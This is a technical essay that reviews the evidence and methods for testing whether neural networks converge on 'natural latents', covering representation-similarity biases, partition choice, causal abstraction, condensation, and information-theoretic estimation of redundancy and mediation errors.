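Several papers from 2026 examine how much of the measured agreement comes from the measurement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two biases that favour large models. One affects scores such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how strongly two networks' activations vary together relative to how much each varies on its own. With n inputs and two unrelated networks that each have d independent, normally distributed activations, a rough calculation gives an average CKA of

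d / (n + d)

With 1,024 inputs, the CKA score of two networks that have nothing in common is about 0.5 if each has 1,024 activations and about 0.8 if each has 4,096. A researcher who compares ever wider models on the same inputs will therefore see CKA rise regardless of what the models have learned.

The other bias comes from depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score by luck.

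To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which image, recalculated the highest score each time, and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry, and say this refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it.

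Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, dispute that the surviving agreement is local. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is about 1% of the set, so an item's "neighbours" may just belong to the same broad category. When they enlarged the set to 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in sets of 1 million and 15 million items. When they kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the set, the agreement between vision and language stayed about the same as the set grew.

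This is evidence against full convergence but not necessarily against natural latents. If image and text models agree only on broad categories, a category could still be redundant over both. But two vision models also agree on fine distinctions within a category, so the category alone would probably be a poor mediator between them.

Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models don't continue the upward trend on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, trace much of this to the captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on a broad knowledge test and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed human ones. It was still 0.59 with the detailed captions cut to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems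 to matter more than length. Even with good captions, the overlap between vision and language was only a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

Captions can change rankings too, because people describe the same scene differently and some models are more sensitive than others to those differences. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, used several captions per scene to estimate and remove this effect. On single captions, a small sentence encoder with 22 million parameters agreed with a vision model more than any of the language models with about 7 billion parameters did. After the correction, the encoder fell behind the Pythia models on one of the two datasets.

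The evidence for coarse agreement between vision and language models looks solid, but the evidence that better models agree more depends on the score and the captions. None of these scores measures redundancy or mediation. Two networks could both preserve their input completely but arrange it so differently that they share almost no neighbours, and every property of the input would still be perfectly redundant over them.

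### Agreement in dynamics but not in weights

Huang and Rajan (2026) come closer to the random-seed design in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained 3,400 small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and feed their state from each step into the next. The four tasks included remembering a value across a delay and keeping track of a position. For each task, they trained 50 networks to about the same performance, then compared the networks' behaviour on sequences twice as long as those in training, the dynamics of their internal states, and their weights, allowing for the arbitrary order of the neurons.

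Harder tasks made the networks more alike in dynamics and behaviour but less alike in weights. Stronger feature learning, meaning greater change in a network's internal representations during training, also made the dynamics more alike and the weights less alike. The paper is inconsistent about how this affects behaviour, reporting more variation between networks in a heading and a figure but less in one sentence. Larger networks and penalties that favoured simpler weights both increased agreement in dynamics, behaviour and weights.

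A claim that networks "agree across seeds" therefore needs to specify a level. But these results concern similarity, which can behave quite differently from redundancy. The training setup was fixed for each task, so independently seeded networks share no information at any level, however similar they are.

Suppose instead that the task is uncertain and we want to infer it from a single network. The weights determine the network's internal states and behaviour on any input, so they contain at least as much information about the task as either of those. The weights would therefore have the lowest redundancy error, even though they differ most between seeds. In practice, a probe might still do better on the internal states, because information in the weights can be very hard to extract.

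### Shared data or a shared world?

The most serious objection to this evidence is that the networks learned from similar data. Vision models learn mostly from photographs that people chose to take, and language models learn from text that people chose to write. A vision model and a language model might agree about cars because people photograph and write about cars, rather than because cars are a natural category for any mind.

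When networks differ only in their random seed, their common cause could be human culture instead of the world itself. For example, photographers tend to put their subject in the middle of the frame. Every network trained on photographs could reflect that habit, whatever its seed, so the habit would be redundant across the networks. But the habit is a fact about photographers, and a network trained on satellite images might not reflect it.

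Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, develop this objection into a rival theory. "Umwelt" is a biologist's term for the world as a particular organism perceives it. A bee sees ultraviolet but not red, so its Umwelt differs from ours. The paper argues that networks and brains have similar representations where their constraints, including data, architecture and goals, overlap. It points out that most studies of convergence use similar image collections and just two families of architecture, convolutional networks and transformers.

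The two theories differ most in what they predict about disagreement. If there is one best representation, networks should differ from it mostly because of noise or lack of ability. Bosch and colleagues instead expect systematic differences, with similar systems forming clusters, each adapted to its own constraints. As evidence, they note that most classically trained vision networks rely heavily on texture to recognise objects, whereas people rely more on overall shape.

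Huh and colleagues' paper predates these critics but offers a partial reply. They argue that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so networks that learn more tasks from more data have fewer ways to differ. They add that larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, and that training tends to favour simple solutions. On this view, narrow networks disagree because they haven't learned enough yet.

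Recurrent networks' dynamics became more alike when the tasks were harder, which supports this argument on a small scale. But each group of networks learned the same task, so this finding doesn't address the objection about shared data. The reply also makes the hypothesis difficult to test, since its defenders can always blame disagreement on too little data. Critics add that pooling every available dataset wouldn't fully solve the problem, because people also chose what every telescope and medical scanner measures.

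Networks sometimes agree even when their data differ a lot. Huh and colleagues learned an arrangement of colours from their co-occurrence in photographs, without using any text. It was roughly the same as the arrangement that language models learn from words, and both resembled human colour perception. This agreement is hard to explain by people's descriptions of the photographs. Human vision may still have played a part, though, since engineers design cameras to record colours the way our eyes see them.

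The two sides agree on more than the names of their theories suggest. Huh and colleagues accept that researchers may be steering AI towards human-like representations, and that special-purpose systems might not converge. Bosch and colleagues accept that some basic features may be universal, such as solid objects, which vision, touch and echolocation can all detect. They disagree about how common such features are. For someone who only wants to read the concepts of networks trained on human data, agreement between networks that comes from the data may be enough. Such agreement is much weaker support for a claim about many different minds.

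### What different data and architectures add

Gurnee and colleagues varied only the seed because they assumed it was the smallest change, and hoped the result would roughly bound the similarity to expect after larger changes. A neuron that has no match in another seed is unlikely to have one in a different architecture. Finding a match across seeds is much weaker evidence that the neuron would have one in a different architecture, because the networks differ only in seed.

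The random-seed design is a baseline for seeing what each further change to training adds to the test. Suppose a network's weights record every influence on its training, and these influences are uncertain and independent. Then the exact natural latent over a set of networks is the list of influences they share, because the whole list can be recovered from any one network and the networks are independent given the list.

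| What differs between the networks | What they still share |
| --- | --- |
| Seed | Sample of data, source of data, architecture, world |
| Seed and sample | Source of data, architecture, world |
| Seed, sample and source | Architecture, world |
| Seed, sample, source and architecture | World |

The last row is an ideal, because if every source consists of photographs, the photographers' habits remain in the "world" row however many sources there are. To remove them, the experimenter would need networks trained on something else, such as sonar or physical simulations. For a similar reason, Bosch and colleagues recommend sampling data, architectures and objectives much more broadly, to find out where agreement stops.

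It also helps to change one influence at a time. The 78 vision models differed in architecture, objective and training data all at once, so it is hard to tell from their agreement which of these matters most. Kutlu mentions a controlled study by Umar and Laio (2026), in which agreement between networks depended on the amount of training data and how noisy it was.

When the inputs are random, adding a new architecture helps only if that network discards information that the others keep. Language models of very different designs may all preserve the whole prompt, so the experimenter would still need a restriction, such as using only simple probes.

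The agent design requires the two networks' predictions about X_1 and X_2 to match, so training them on very different data is a problem. Two seeds of one model may come close to matching, but a network trained on holiday photographs and another trained on X-rays probably won't.

A set of networks can also be too varied for the redundancy test. If one network in the set has never encountered a dog, "dog" fails strong redundancy over the whole set, even if every other network represents it perfectly. If networks form clusters, as Bosch and colleagues predict, there could be many natural latents within each cluster but almost none over the whole set. The choice of which networks to include can therefore determine the result as much as the choice between neurons and features.

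## Does any choice avoid presupposing the abstractions under test?

Every kind of observable so far has left the experimenter with something to choose, such as the size of a dictionary, the grouping of neurons or the set of networks. These choices matter more because experimenters tend to pick units that already seem meaningful, such as features with readable descriptions or photographs that all show dogs. A test of natural abstraction is supposed to establish which units are meaningful, so it is circular to pick observables because they look like real concepts and then treat the result as evidence that the concepts are real.

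The theory's own examples have this problem. The general properties of dogs are supposed to be a natural latent over large batches of dogs, but someone must already know which animals are dogs to fill the batches. In an online discussion of natural latents, one reader objected that the definition of an abstraction shouldn't depend on already having it.

### Harmless and harmful assumptions

Any test must assume some division into observables, but many divisions are harmless. Wentworth and Lorell could split 1,000 die rolls into the first 500 and the last 500 without knowing the die's bias. A division is harmless in this sense if the experimenter chooses it without reference to the concept being tested.

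Presupposing an abstraction is harmful if the partition encodes the concept being tested. Suppose someone picks the 50 neurons that respond most reliably to dogs, divides them into two groups and finds that "dog" is redundant over the groups. Picking cat neurons could have given the same result for cats. The redundancy comes from the selection, so it is little evidence of how the rest of the layer responds to dogs.

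There are about 2^994 ways to divide 1,000 neurons into two groups of 500, so this kind of selection can put up to 994 bits into the choice of division, far more than it takes to describe most concepts. A random division also takes about 994 bits to write down, but those bits are unrelated to any concept. The harm therefore depends on how the division was related to the concept when the experimenter chose it, not on how complicated the division is.

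New data won't always expose the problem. In the earlier example of four bits with an even number of 1s, each way of pairing the bits gave a different natural latent with no error, so every pairing would pass the test on any amount of new data.

### Units from the architecture

One way to avoid the circularity is to take the units from a source that nobody designed around the concept being tested. In physics, that source might be locality, though it narrows the choice of units less than it first seems to. In a network, it would be the architecture, since engineers choose the neurons, layers and token positions before training begins.

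Tokens, single neurons and full layer states mostly avoid presupposing the abstractions under test. Tokens are a partial exception, because a language model's vocabulary usually gives frequent strings of letters their own tokens, so a common word like "dog" may be a unit before the model has learned anything. Units that avoid this problem can still be uninformative. The full states of two layers always have an exact natural latent, and single neurons nearly always fail strong redundancy.

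Another problem is that what a network learns need not divide along the units its engineers defined. Researchers in causal abstraction, a neighbouring field, have studied this in some detail. They start with a proposed algorithm for a task and look for parts of the network that correspond to its steps. To test a match, they replace one part's activations with those from a different input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

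In one of their standard tasks, a network receives two pairs of objects and has to output whether the relation in the first pair, same or different, is also the relation in the second. The obvious algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair are the same, then compares the two results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small hand-built network that does this with two neurons for each pair. One neuron computes x_1 − x_2 and the other x_2 − x_1, with negative results replaced by zero, so the objects are the same exactly when the two neurons have equal activations. If the inputs are random bits, knowing the activation of either neuron alone leaves 0.69 bits of uncertainty about whether the objects match, while knowing both leaves none. Someone who knows the algorithm would immediately group these two neurons together.

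Geiger and colleagues review earlier experiments on trained networks in which researchers could not find groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's intermediate steps. The researchers found the steps after rotating the axes of a hidden layer, but they had to search for those axes with the algorithm already in mind.

### If any change of axes is allowed

That search needs limits. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if experimenters can apply any invertible function to each layer, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer preserves the whole input and can still lead to any output, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

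Sutter and colleagues found this problem in experiments with Pythia language models. In each test sentence, one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. With a flexible nonlinear map, the algorithm perfectly fitted models with random weights, which can't do the task. The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map gave a nearly perfect fit from the start.

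Linear maps gave more sensible results. Their fit rose roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training. But allowing only linear maps assumes that the network encodes concepts linearly, much as using an SAE assumes a particular geometry. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable with a nonlinear encoding in a pretrained large language model, but researchers have found such encodings in small recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to trade off a map's complexity against its accuracy.

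Natural latents have the same problem, and the proof is short. Let A be the full state of a layer and let Λ be any property of A, such as whether the text contains an odd number of e's. Choose the observables

X_1 = A and X_2 = Λ

X_1 and X_2 together contain the same information as A. Because X_2 is a function of X_1, Λ passes the test for a natural latent exactly, just as the later of two layers always does. Every property of the layer is therefore an exact natural latent over some pair of observables.

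This construction seems illegitimate because X_2 just repeats part of X_1, but a change of axes can hide the repetition. For any finite set of inputs with distinct states, a smooth, invertible map can replace the layer's numbers with equally many new ones, so that the first identifies the whole state and the second gives Λ. If there are fewer inputs than axes, an invertible linear map is usually enough. Rotations allow much less freedom because they must preserve all distances.

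Geiger and colleagues accept Sutter and colleagues' theorem but deny that it makes the approach trivial. They think an unrestricted map can show that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, but that a good explanation must also predict what happens with new inputs. If a child really compares relations, someone who has tested the child on shapes and faces should be able to predict the child's answers for arrows. Sutter and colleagues' results fit this view, because the map failed when the test sentences used names absent from its training data.

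Requiring maps to generalise is a good way to exclude those that have memorised their inputs, including the trick above. It doesn't help us choose between partitions that all generalise, such as the three pairings of four bits.

### Finding the units and the latents together

Perhaps the experimenter doesn't need to choose the units first. In the discussion about dogs, the defence of natural latents was that mutual definitions are often sound. For example, if we define x as 2y and y as x/2, the two definitions are the same equation, so infinitely many pairs satisfy them. If we instead define y as x − 3, the definitions still refer to each other, but the only solution is x = 6 and y = 3.

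Clustering algorithms work like the second case, because a cluster's centre and its membership depend on each other. For example, an algorithm might sort the numbers 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12 into two groups, starting with a guess that the centres are 1 and 2. Assigning each number to the nearer centre gives the groups {1} and {2, 3, 10, 11, 12}, whose averages are 1 and 7.6. Repeating the step with these averages as the new centres gives {1, 2, 3} and {10, 11, 12}, and the centres move to 2 and 11, where they stay. The algorithm finds these groups without being given them in advance. In the same way, people could learn which animals are dogs while learning what dogs are like.

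This answers the charge of circular definition, but the experimenter can still choose the axes, a point conceded in the defence. That choice can determine which split fits best. Suppose there are four animals, one small and brown, one small and white, one large and brown, and one large and white. With one column for size and one for colour, splitting them by size or by colour works equally well. If the experimenter records height, length and weight as three separate columns, the split by size has a third of the error of the split by colour. With one column for size and three for the colour of the ears, tail and paws, the split by colour would have the lower error.

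The defence is that the choice of axes should not matter much for real categories. We can recognise a dog by its genome, face, fur or bark, so most broad selections of properties should produce the same cluster. The reader who raised the objection replied that we look at fur and barks because we already know what dogs are like, and that there are nearly infinitely many other properties. The reply seems right, at least in that robustness across the properties people normally consider is evidence about those properties and could fail for others.

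A joint search over a network's units and latents would also need a limit on the size of the observables, since merging everything into one brings both errors to zero. The search may have several solutions. According to the defence, these should form a small, discrete set. The four bits do have such a set, but its three solutions are pairwise independent. SAEs similarly fit their directions and activations together, and they can learn quite different features from different starting weights.

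### Green, grue and causal variables

Philosophers were already arguing about this freedom in the 1950s, when Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

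"Green" is no more basic than "grue" as a matter of logic, even though the definition of "grue" mentions a date. Goodman showed this by adding the word "bleen", with the colours the other way round. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Goodman preferred "green" because people have successfully used it for predictions in the past. A test of natural abstraction can't rely on that reason, because it should avoid favouring the concepts people already use.

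Goodman's original puzzle doesn't affect the two conditions. Suppose all emeralds have the same colour, green or blue with equal probability, and the observables are one stone examined before the date and one examined after it. Colour is an exact natural latent. If we relabel the stones as grue or bleen, the label on either stone still reveals the colour, since we know which stone is which. Relabelling within an observable never changes the errors, so the test also can't determine whether an agent thinks in terms of green or grue.

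The problem comes from relabelling that mixes the observables. Frederick Eberhardt has extended Goodman's puzzle to causal variables, where two different sets of variables can describe the same system equally well. Geiger and colleagues give an example based on the matching task. In one circuit, B_1 is true when the first pair of objects match, B_2 is true when the second pair match, and the output is true when B_1 and B_2 agree. In another circuit, D_1 is the same as B_1, but D_2 is computed directly from all four objects and equals the output. Each circuit's second variable can be defined from the other circuit's variables. D_2 is true exactly when B_1 and B_2 agree, and B_2 is true exactly when D_1 and D_2 agree.

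Suppose that in the data the two pairs always have the same relation as each other, and that "same" and "different" are equally common. Then B_1 and B_2 are always equal, and their shared value is an exact one-bit natural latent. D_2 is always "yes", so it shares no information with D_1, and the only natural latent over D_1 and D_2 is a constant.

James Woodward, known for analysing causes in terms of interventions, has proposed ways to choose between sets of variables, including preferring variables that we can set independently of one another. This rules out some bad choices, such as listing one quantity twice. It doesn't decide between the two sets in this example, because D_1 and D_2 can be set independently in their own circuit, just as B_1 and B_2 can in theirs. Setting B_1 inside the second circuit requires rewiring it, but Geiger and colleagues point out that a purely interventionist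 account gives no reason to object to that.

### Keeping only what survives many partitions

If no single partition is privileged, the experimenter could test latents on many partitions and keep only those that pass on most. This would keep the bias of a die and reject the latents of the four bits.

But the experimenter must decide which partitions count. If the experimenter allows every invertible change of axes, nothing of interest survives, because some change of axes will always put all the information about a concept in one place. With a narrower family, such as all divisions of a layer's neurons into equal-sized groups, whether a concept survives depends on the number of groups. Suppose a few of a layer's 1,000 neurons each reveal a concept perfectly, and the rest reveal nothing about it. The table gives the share of random divisions in which every group reveals the concept.

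| Neurons that reveal the concept | Two groups of 500 | Four groups of 250 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 6 | 97% | 38% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 99% |

A concept encoded in six neurons looks robust or fragile depending on how finely the experimenter divides the layer. Choosing a family of partitions is still an assumption, but a much weaker one than choosing a single partition, because the same family can be used for every concept.

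Requiring a latent to survive too broad a range of choices of observables can also rule out real abstractions. Suppose two cylinders of gas push against each other through a movable wall. At equilibrium they have the same pressure but can have different temperatures. If the observables are all chunks of gas from the first cylinder, they share a pressure and a temperature, but if they are one chunk from each cylinder, they share only the pressure. An experimenter who required a latent to survive both choices would reject temperature, the theory's standard example of a natural latent. Some abstractions apply to only one part of a system, so their failure elsewhere isn't evidence against them.

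### A latent for every set of dogs

Even when the units are fixed, the experimenter chooses which examples to include. Another reader of the work on natural latents pointed out that every subset of a collection of dogs has its own shared summary. Three-legged grey dogs share everything that dogs share, plus three legs and grey fur. A collection of twenty dogs has more than a million subsets, and no agent could learn a separate concept for each, so the theory needs a way to predict which concepts an agent will learn.

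Entropy removes part of this problem. If every dog in the data has three legs, "three-legged" never varies, so it has no entropy and can't be an informative latent. It becomes informative only when different datasets contain different kinds of dog.

The way an experimenter samples data can create a natural latent that means nothing. Suppose the experimenter arbitrarily divides 16 dogs into two teams of eight. For each trial, a coin flip selects a team, and the experimenter draws two dogs from it at random, with replacement. If the two observables are the identities of the dogs drawn, either one reveals the team, and the draws are independent given the team. The team is therefore an exact one-bit natural latent. There are 6,435 ways to form the teams, and each produces its own exact latent. If the experimenter instead draws both dogs independently from all 16, these latents disappear.

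Someone made a similar complaint about an example in which two people's pictures contain the same random green lines, which makes the lines a natural latent over the pictures. A commenter replied that the choice of pictures is arbitrary, not the latent itself. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but the person running the test still has to choose the objects.

The world does limit the choice somewhat, since dogs come in breeds and litters but not in arbitrary teams of eight. The same commenter suggested that natural latents form a hierarchy. Fir trees share details that other trees lack, so "tree" can't account for everything two firs have in common, and a mixed collection of individual trees may have no natural latent. But "tree" could be a natural latent over the summaries of firs, acacias and elms. This would explain why agents learn a few levels of categories instead of millions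 of subsets. In such a hierarchy, the observables at one level are the latents from the level below, so a bad choice at the bottom could affect everything above it.

### Abstractions relative to an observer

A more radical response is to accept that abstractions depend on the observer. In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood argues that when two systems converge on the same abstractions, they do so almost entirely because they are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", and someone who has never come across a computer won't have the concept "laptop". A tarantula doesn't have the brain to understand what Bulgaria is, and honeybees recognise dances that matter to them but not to most people.

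Harwood's clearest example is a game on a 6-by-6 grid of black or white pixels, in which a player can flip one pixel at a time. One player scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making a white rim around a black square. If both have to use short programs, the first will probably develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "middle". They see the same grid and have the same abilities, so the difference comes only from their goals.

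Harwood argues that if we add conditions to the hypothesis to exclude all such cases, it comes close to saying that identical systems form identical abstractions. Harwood also discusses a more promising fix, suggested by Alex Altair, in which small changes in a system's goals would change its abstractions only slightly, and large differences in abstractions would require exponentially different goals. Nobody in the discussion pointed to a worked-out version of this idea.

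Wentworth replied that the systems need to be in roughly the same environment, but don't need similar senses or goals. People can't see radio waves or infrared light, yet they developed concepts for both as they became more capable. He expects each environment to have a discrete set of natural abstractions. A highly general agent would need nearly all of them, while a narrower one would use some subset. An agent could reason without them, for instance by simulating every particle, but that would take an enormous amount of computation.

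He also said that a failure to converge among agents with different goals would be a classic way to falsify the hypothesis, provided that the goals reward fairly general abilities and the agents actually acquire them. These conditions make a negative result hard to interpret, since a defender can say that the agents weren't capable enough. The claim about discreteness is easier to test. If it is true, agents with different goals should choose from the same list of concepts rather than spread out over a continuum of slightly different ones.

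The pixel game is a weak counterexample to the theory of natural latents. The grid starts in a random configuration, so the pixels are independent and have no natural latent beyond a constant. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect agreement. The game does show that agents form useful concepts that aren't natural latents, and a test based on the two conditions would miss those concepts.

A commenter added that the players' concepts become part of the environment once both players act in it. Suppose we see a finished grid that either player is equally likely to have arranged, and that their patterns differ at 18 of the 36 pixels. If the observables are the left and right halves of the grid, we can identify the player from either half, and the player determines the whole grid, so "which player" is an exact natural latent. If the observables are the 18 pixels that differ and the 18 that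 don't, the second group gives no information about the player, and the latent fails by one bit. The test result therefore depends on how we group the pixels, even though which player arranged the grid is clearly a fact about the world.

The formal theory's translation theorem covers only agents with the same observables, so a researcher can consistently say that a latent is natural relative to a stated set of variables. This wouldn't support the broader claim that very different minds will share the concept, since they may not share the variables.

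### Condensation also starts from given variables

Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation looks for a whole system of latents at once, so it might seem to avoid presupposing the abstractions under test. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation*, explains the theory with an information desk where clerks answer questions from a set of notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps answer. When a guest arrives with several questions, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them, and the aim is to fetch as little text as possible. It therefore helps to put material that fluid mechanics and population dynamics share, such as differential equations, in its own notebook.

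In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables and the answers are the "given variables". Eisenstat proved that if two people condense the same given variables almost perfectly, their latents approximately correspond. So condensation, like the theory of natural latents, takes its variables as given.

According to the review, Eisenstat avoided the term "observable variables" in *Condensation* partly because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. Demski suggests thinking of the given variables as questions of interest, which makes the presupposition explicit because the latents then depend on what someone wants to know. Demski also reports that Eisenstat finds Wentworth's approach too objective and prefers to look for common ground between agents, although the mathematics so far gives conditions under which there is one correct set of latents.

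The four-bit example shows that the condensation depends on the choice of given variables. If each bit is a separate given variable, any two bits are independent, so a perfect system can't have a notebook that serves two of them. The four separate notebooks then hold 4 bits, but the string contains only 3 bits of information, so no perfect condensation exists. If the given variables are two pairs of bits, a perfect condensation does exist, with one shared notebook that records whether the bits in a pair differ. The bits can be paired in three ways, and each pairing has a different shared notebook.

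Condensation handles the subset problem better. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* gives an example with 36 points in four clusters, which form two groups of two. A good condensation has one latent for the shape all the clusters share, one for the centre of each group and one for the centre of each cluster. Every subset of the 36 points could have its own latent, but nearly all of these latents are constant because the points in an arbitrary subset have nothing extra in common.

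Different ways of dividing a system can also produce latents that are related but don't match exactly. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat considers a random walk, where a position moves up or down by one at each step. One person could summarise the walk by its position halfway through, then halfway through each half, and so on, while another cuts it at different times. Their latents don't correspond one to one, but a small number of one person's latents nearly determine each of the other's. This kind of agreement may be more realistic to look for in networks than identical concepts.

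Eisenstat also proposes adding more structure to the given variables. If a latent describes the shape of a region and the variables are the colours of points, scattered points reveal more about the shape than the same number of points close together. Counting variables misses this difference, so he replaces the count with a relation that specifies when one set of points adequately covers another. The theorem gives interesting results for a particular choice of relation, but he notes that it takes the relation as given, and that it would be more satisfying if the choice were itself approximately unique.

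## How can a test be designed so that its result does not rest on one choice?

Every way of choosing observables assumes something, so an experimenter can pick several sets of observables in advance, measure the mediation and redundancy errors for each, and repeat the measurements on cases where no natural abstraction should be found. How informative the results are depends on how well the experimenter can measure the two errors, and redundancy is much easier to measure than mediation.

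### A probe can certify redundancy

Suppose that the latent Λ is the language of a passage. A probe takes the activations X_i and outputs a probability for each language. Its loss on a passage is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right language, and its average loss over new passages is its cross-entropy. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split this into two parts:

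cross-entropy = H(Λ|X_i) + average D_KL(true probabilities ‖ probe's probabilities)

A KL divergence can't be negative, so the cross-entropy is never below H(Λ|X_i). If a probe's cross-entropy averages 0.03 bits over a large enough set of new passages, the redundancy error is at most about 0.03 bits, whatever kind of probe it is.

Confident mistakes can make this bound much weaker. A probe that always gives the right language a probability of 99% has a cross-entropy of 0.014 bits. If it gives the right language a probability of one in a million on just 1% of passages, those passages add 0.2 bits to the cross-entropy.

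Many researchers prefer simple probes, because a powerful one might learn the task instead of reading the answer from the network. Pimentel and colleagues argue that the best-performing probe is always preferable, since it gives the tightest bound. That is right for measuring H(Λ|X_i), but we may learn little about the network from the result. They compared activations from the language model BERT with a control given only the word's identity. For predicting parts of speech, BERT's activations gave a higher estimate than the control in only five of eleven languages.

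A probe on 500 neurons can overfit and do worse than one on 50 of the same neurons. The full set can't contain less information than the subset, so *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (2020) uses the best estimate from any subset. It also divides the estimate by the entropy of the property, which makes estimates for common and rare properties comparable. An experimenter who uses the best subset should pick it on separate data, since the best of many subsets will look good partly by luck.

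A high cross-entropy is much weaker evidence. The activations may not reveal the language, or the probe may be too weak to find it.

### Mediation is easier to refute

With two observables, the mediation error is I(X_1; X_2 | Λ). Estimating this by counting how often each combination of values occurs is impractical for activations, because dividing ten numbers into ten ranges each gives 10 billion combinations. Researchers instead train a network to detect the dependence between X_1 and X_2 that remains given Λ.

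A common method, InfoNCE, gives a network X_1 and, say, 128 candidates for X_2, one of which is the true partner. If the network always picks the right one, the two observables share at least log₂ 128 = 7 bits. To condition on language, the experimenter draws all the candidates from passages in the same language. If the network can then narrow the 128 candidates to the 16 on the right topic, the observables still share about 3 bits given the language.

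On new data, this method gives a lower bound on the shared information, apart from sampling error. A clearly positive result therefore refutes exact mediation, but a result near zero may only mean that the network failed to detect a dependence. For redundancy, success is proof, but failure is inconclusive. When a latent appears to pass, the test has shown only that the latent is redundant and that nobody has found a remaining dependence.

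Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, show that estimates of mutual information can be far off. They passed two related variables through separate fixed networks with random weights, and every estimator they tried gave too low a value, even with fresh data at every training step. Estimates for activations may have the same problem, since activations are also outputs of nonlinear networks. InfoNCE estimates can't exceed their 7-bit limit, and another method, SMILE, can overestimate when the true value is high, so it could wrongly refute mediation.

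They found that estimation can work with little data if the dependence runs through a few underlying dimensions. In one benchmark, 256 samples of 500-dimensional data were enough. They recommend repeating the estimate on smaller subsets to check for bias, and reporting a confidence interval. Their method would work well for a compact natural latent, but two halves of a layer may share far more than a few dimensions.

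There is also a shortcut that needs no conditioning. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (July 2026) derives an identity that holds for any latent over any two observables:

I(Λ; X_2 | X_1) + I(Λ; X_1 | X_2) = I(Λ; X_1, X_2) − I(X_1; X_2) + I(X_1; X_2 | Λ)

The left-hand side is the sum of the two redundancy errors in their looser form, so it can't be negative. And Λ can't carry more information about the observables than its own entropy. Therefore

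I(X_1; X_2 | Λ) ≥ I(X_1; X_2) − H(Λ)

When four languages are equally common, H(Λ) is 2 bits. If two observables share at least 7 bits, language fails the mediation condition by at least 5 bits, and the experimenter can conclude this without sorting the passages by language.

### Bits need a scale

Suppose that an experimenter records a network's activations on 10,000 passages and no two passages produce the same activations. Within that sample, the activations identify the passage, so every label has a redundancy error of zero, even one assigned by coin flips. Any two observables that take a different value on every passage also seem to share log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, bits. Testing the probe on new passages solves the first problem, because the activations can't predict the coin flips for those passages.

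It doesn't solve the second problem. If two observables contain exactly the same continuous number, they share infinitely many bits. Adding independent noise to each makes the amount finite, but it then depends on the size of the noise. If the number is normally distributed and the noise has a tenth of its standard deviation, the two noisy copies share 2.8 bits. With a hundredth they share 6.1 bits, and with a thousandth 9.5. If the observables share 100 such numbers, each tenfold reduction in the noise adds about 330 bits to the mediation error of a constant. A mediation error in bits therefore means little unless the experimenter also reports the noise level or the rounding.

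Noise usually rules out exact natural latents, as one mislabelled dog in 1,000 did for two networks, and it also limits how small the errors of approximate ones can be. For two normally distributed numbers with a correlation of 0.9, the formulas in *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* imply that no latent can get both errors below 0.18 bits. An experimenter who required errors below 0.1 bits would therefore reject every latent for such a pair. The minimum rises towards 0.21 bits as the correlation approaches 1, but is zero when the numbers are identical. Language can avoid this minimum if the noise is small compared with the gaps between languages, because the activations then fall into separate clusters.

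Restricting the probe is another way to set a scale. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures usable information, which counts only what a stated family of probes can extract. Such measures need not obey the ordinary rules of information theory. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proves that, under its own measure of this kind, extra information can increase uncertainty and processing data can create information. This is one reason the translation guarantee can fail when both conditions are measured only with simple probes. A simple probe's cross-entropy is still a valid bound on the true redundancy error.

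### Searching for the latent

An experimenter doesn't have to start with a concept such as language. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* gives a target for an automatic search. If Λ is a function of the observables, then

sum of redundancy errors = n·H(Λ) − [I(X_1; Λ) + ... + I(X_n; Λ)]

mediation error = T + H(Λ) − [I(X_1; Λ) + ... + I(X_n; Λ)]

where T is the mediation error of a constant. The same sum appears in both lines. Among latents with a given entropy, the one with the largest sum therefore has the smallest errors of both kinds.

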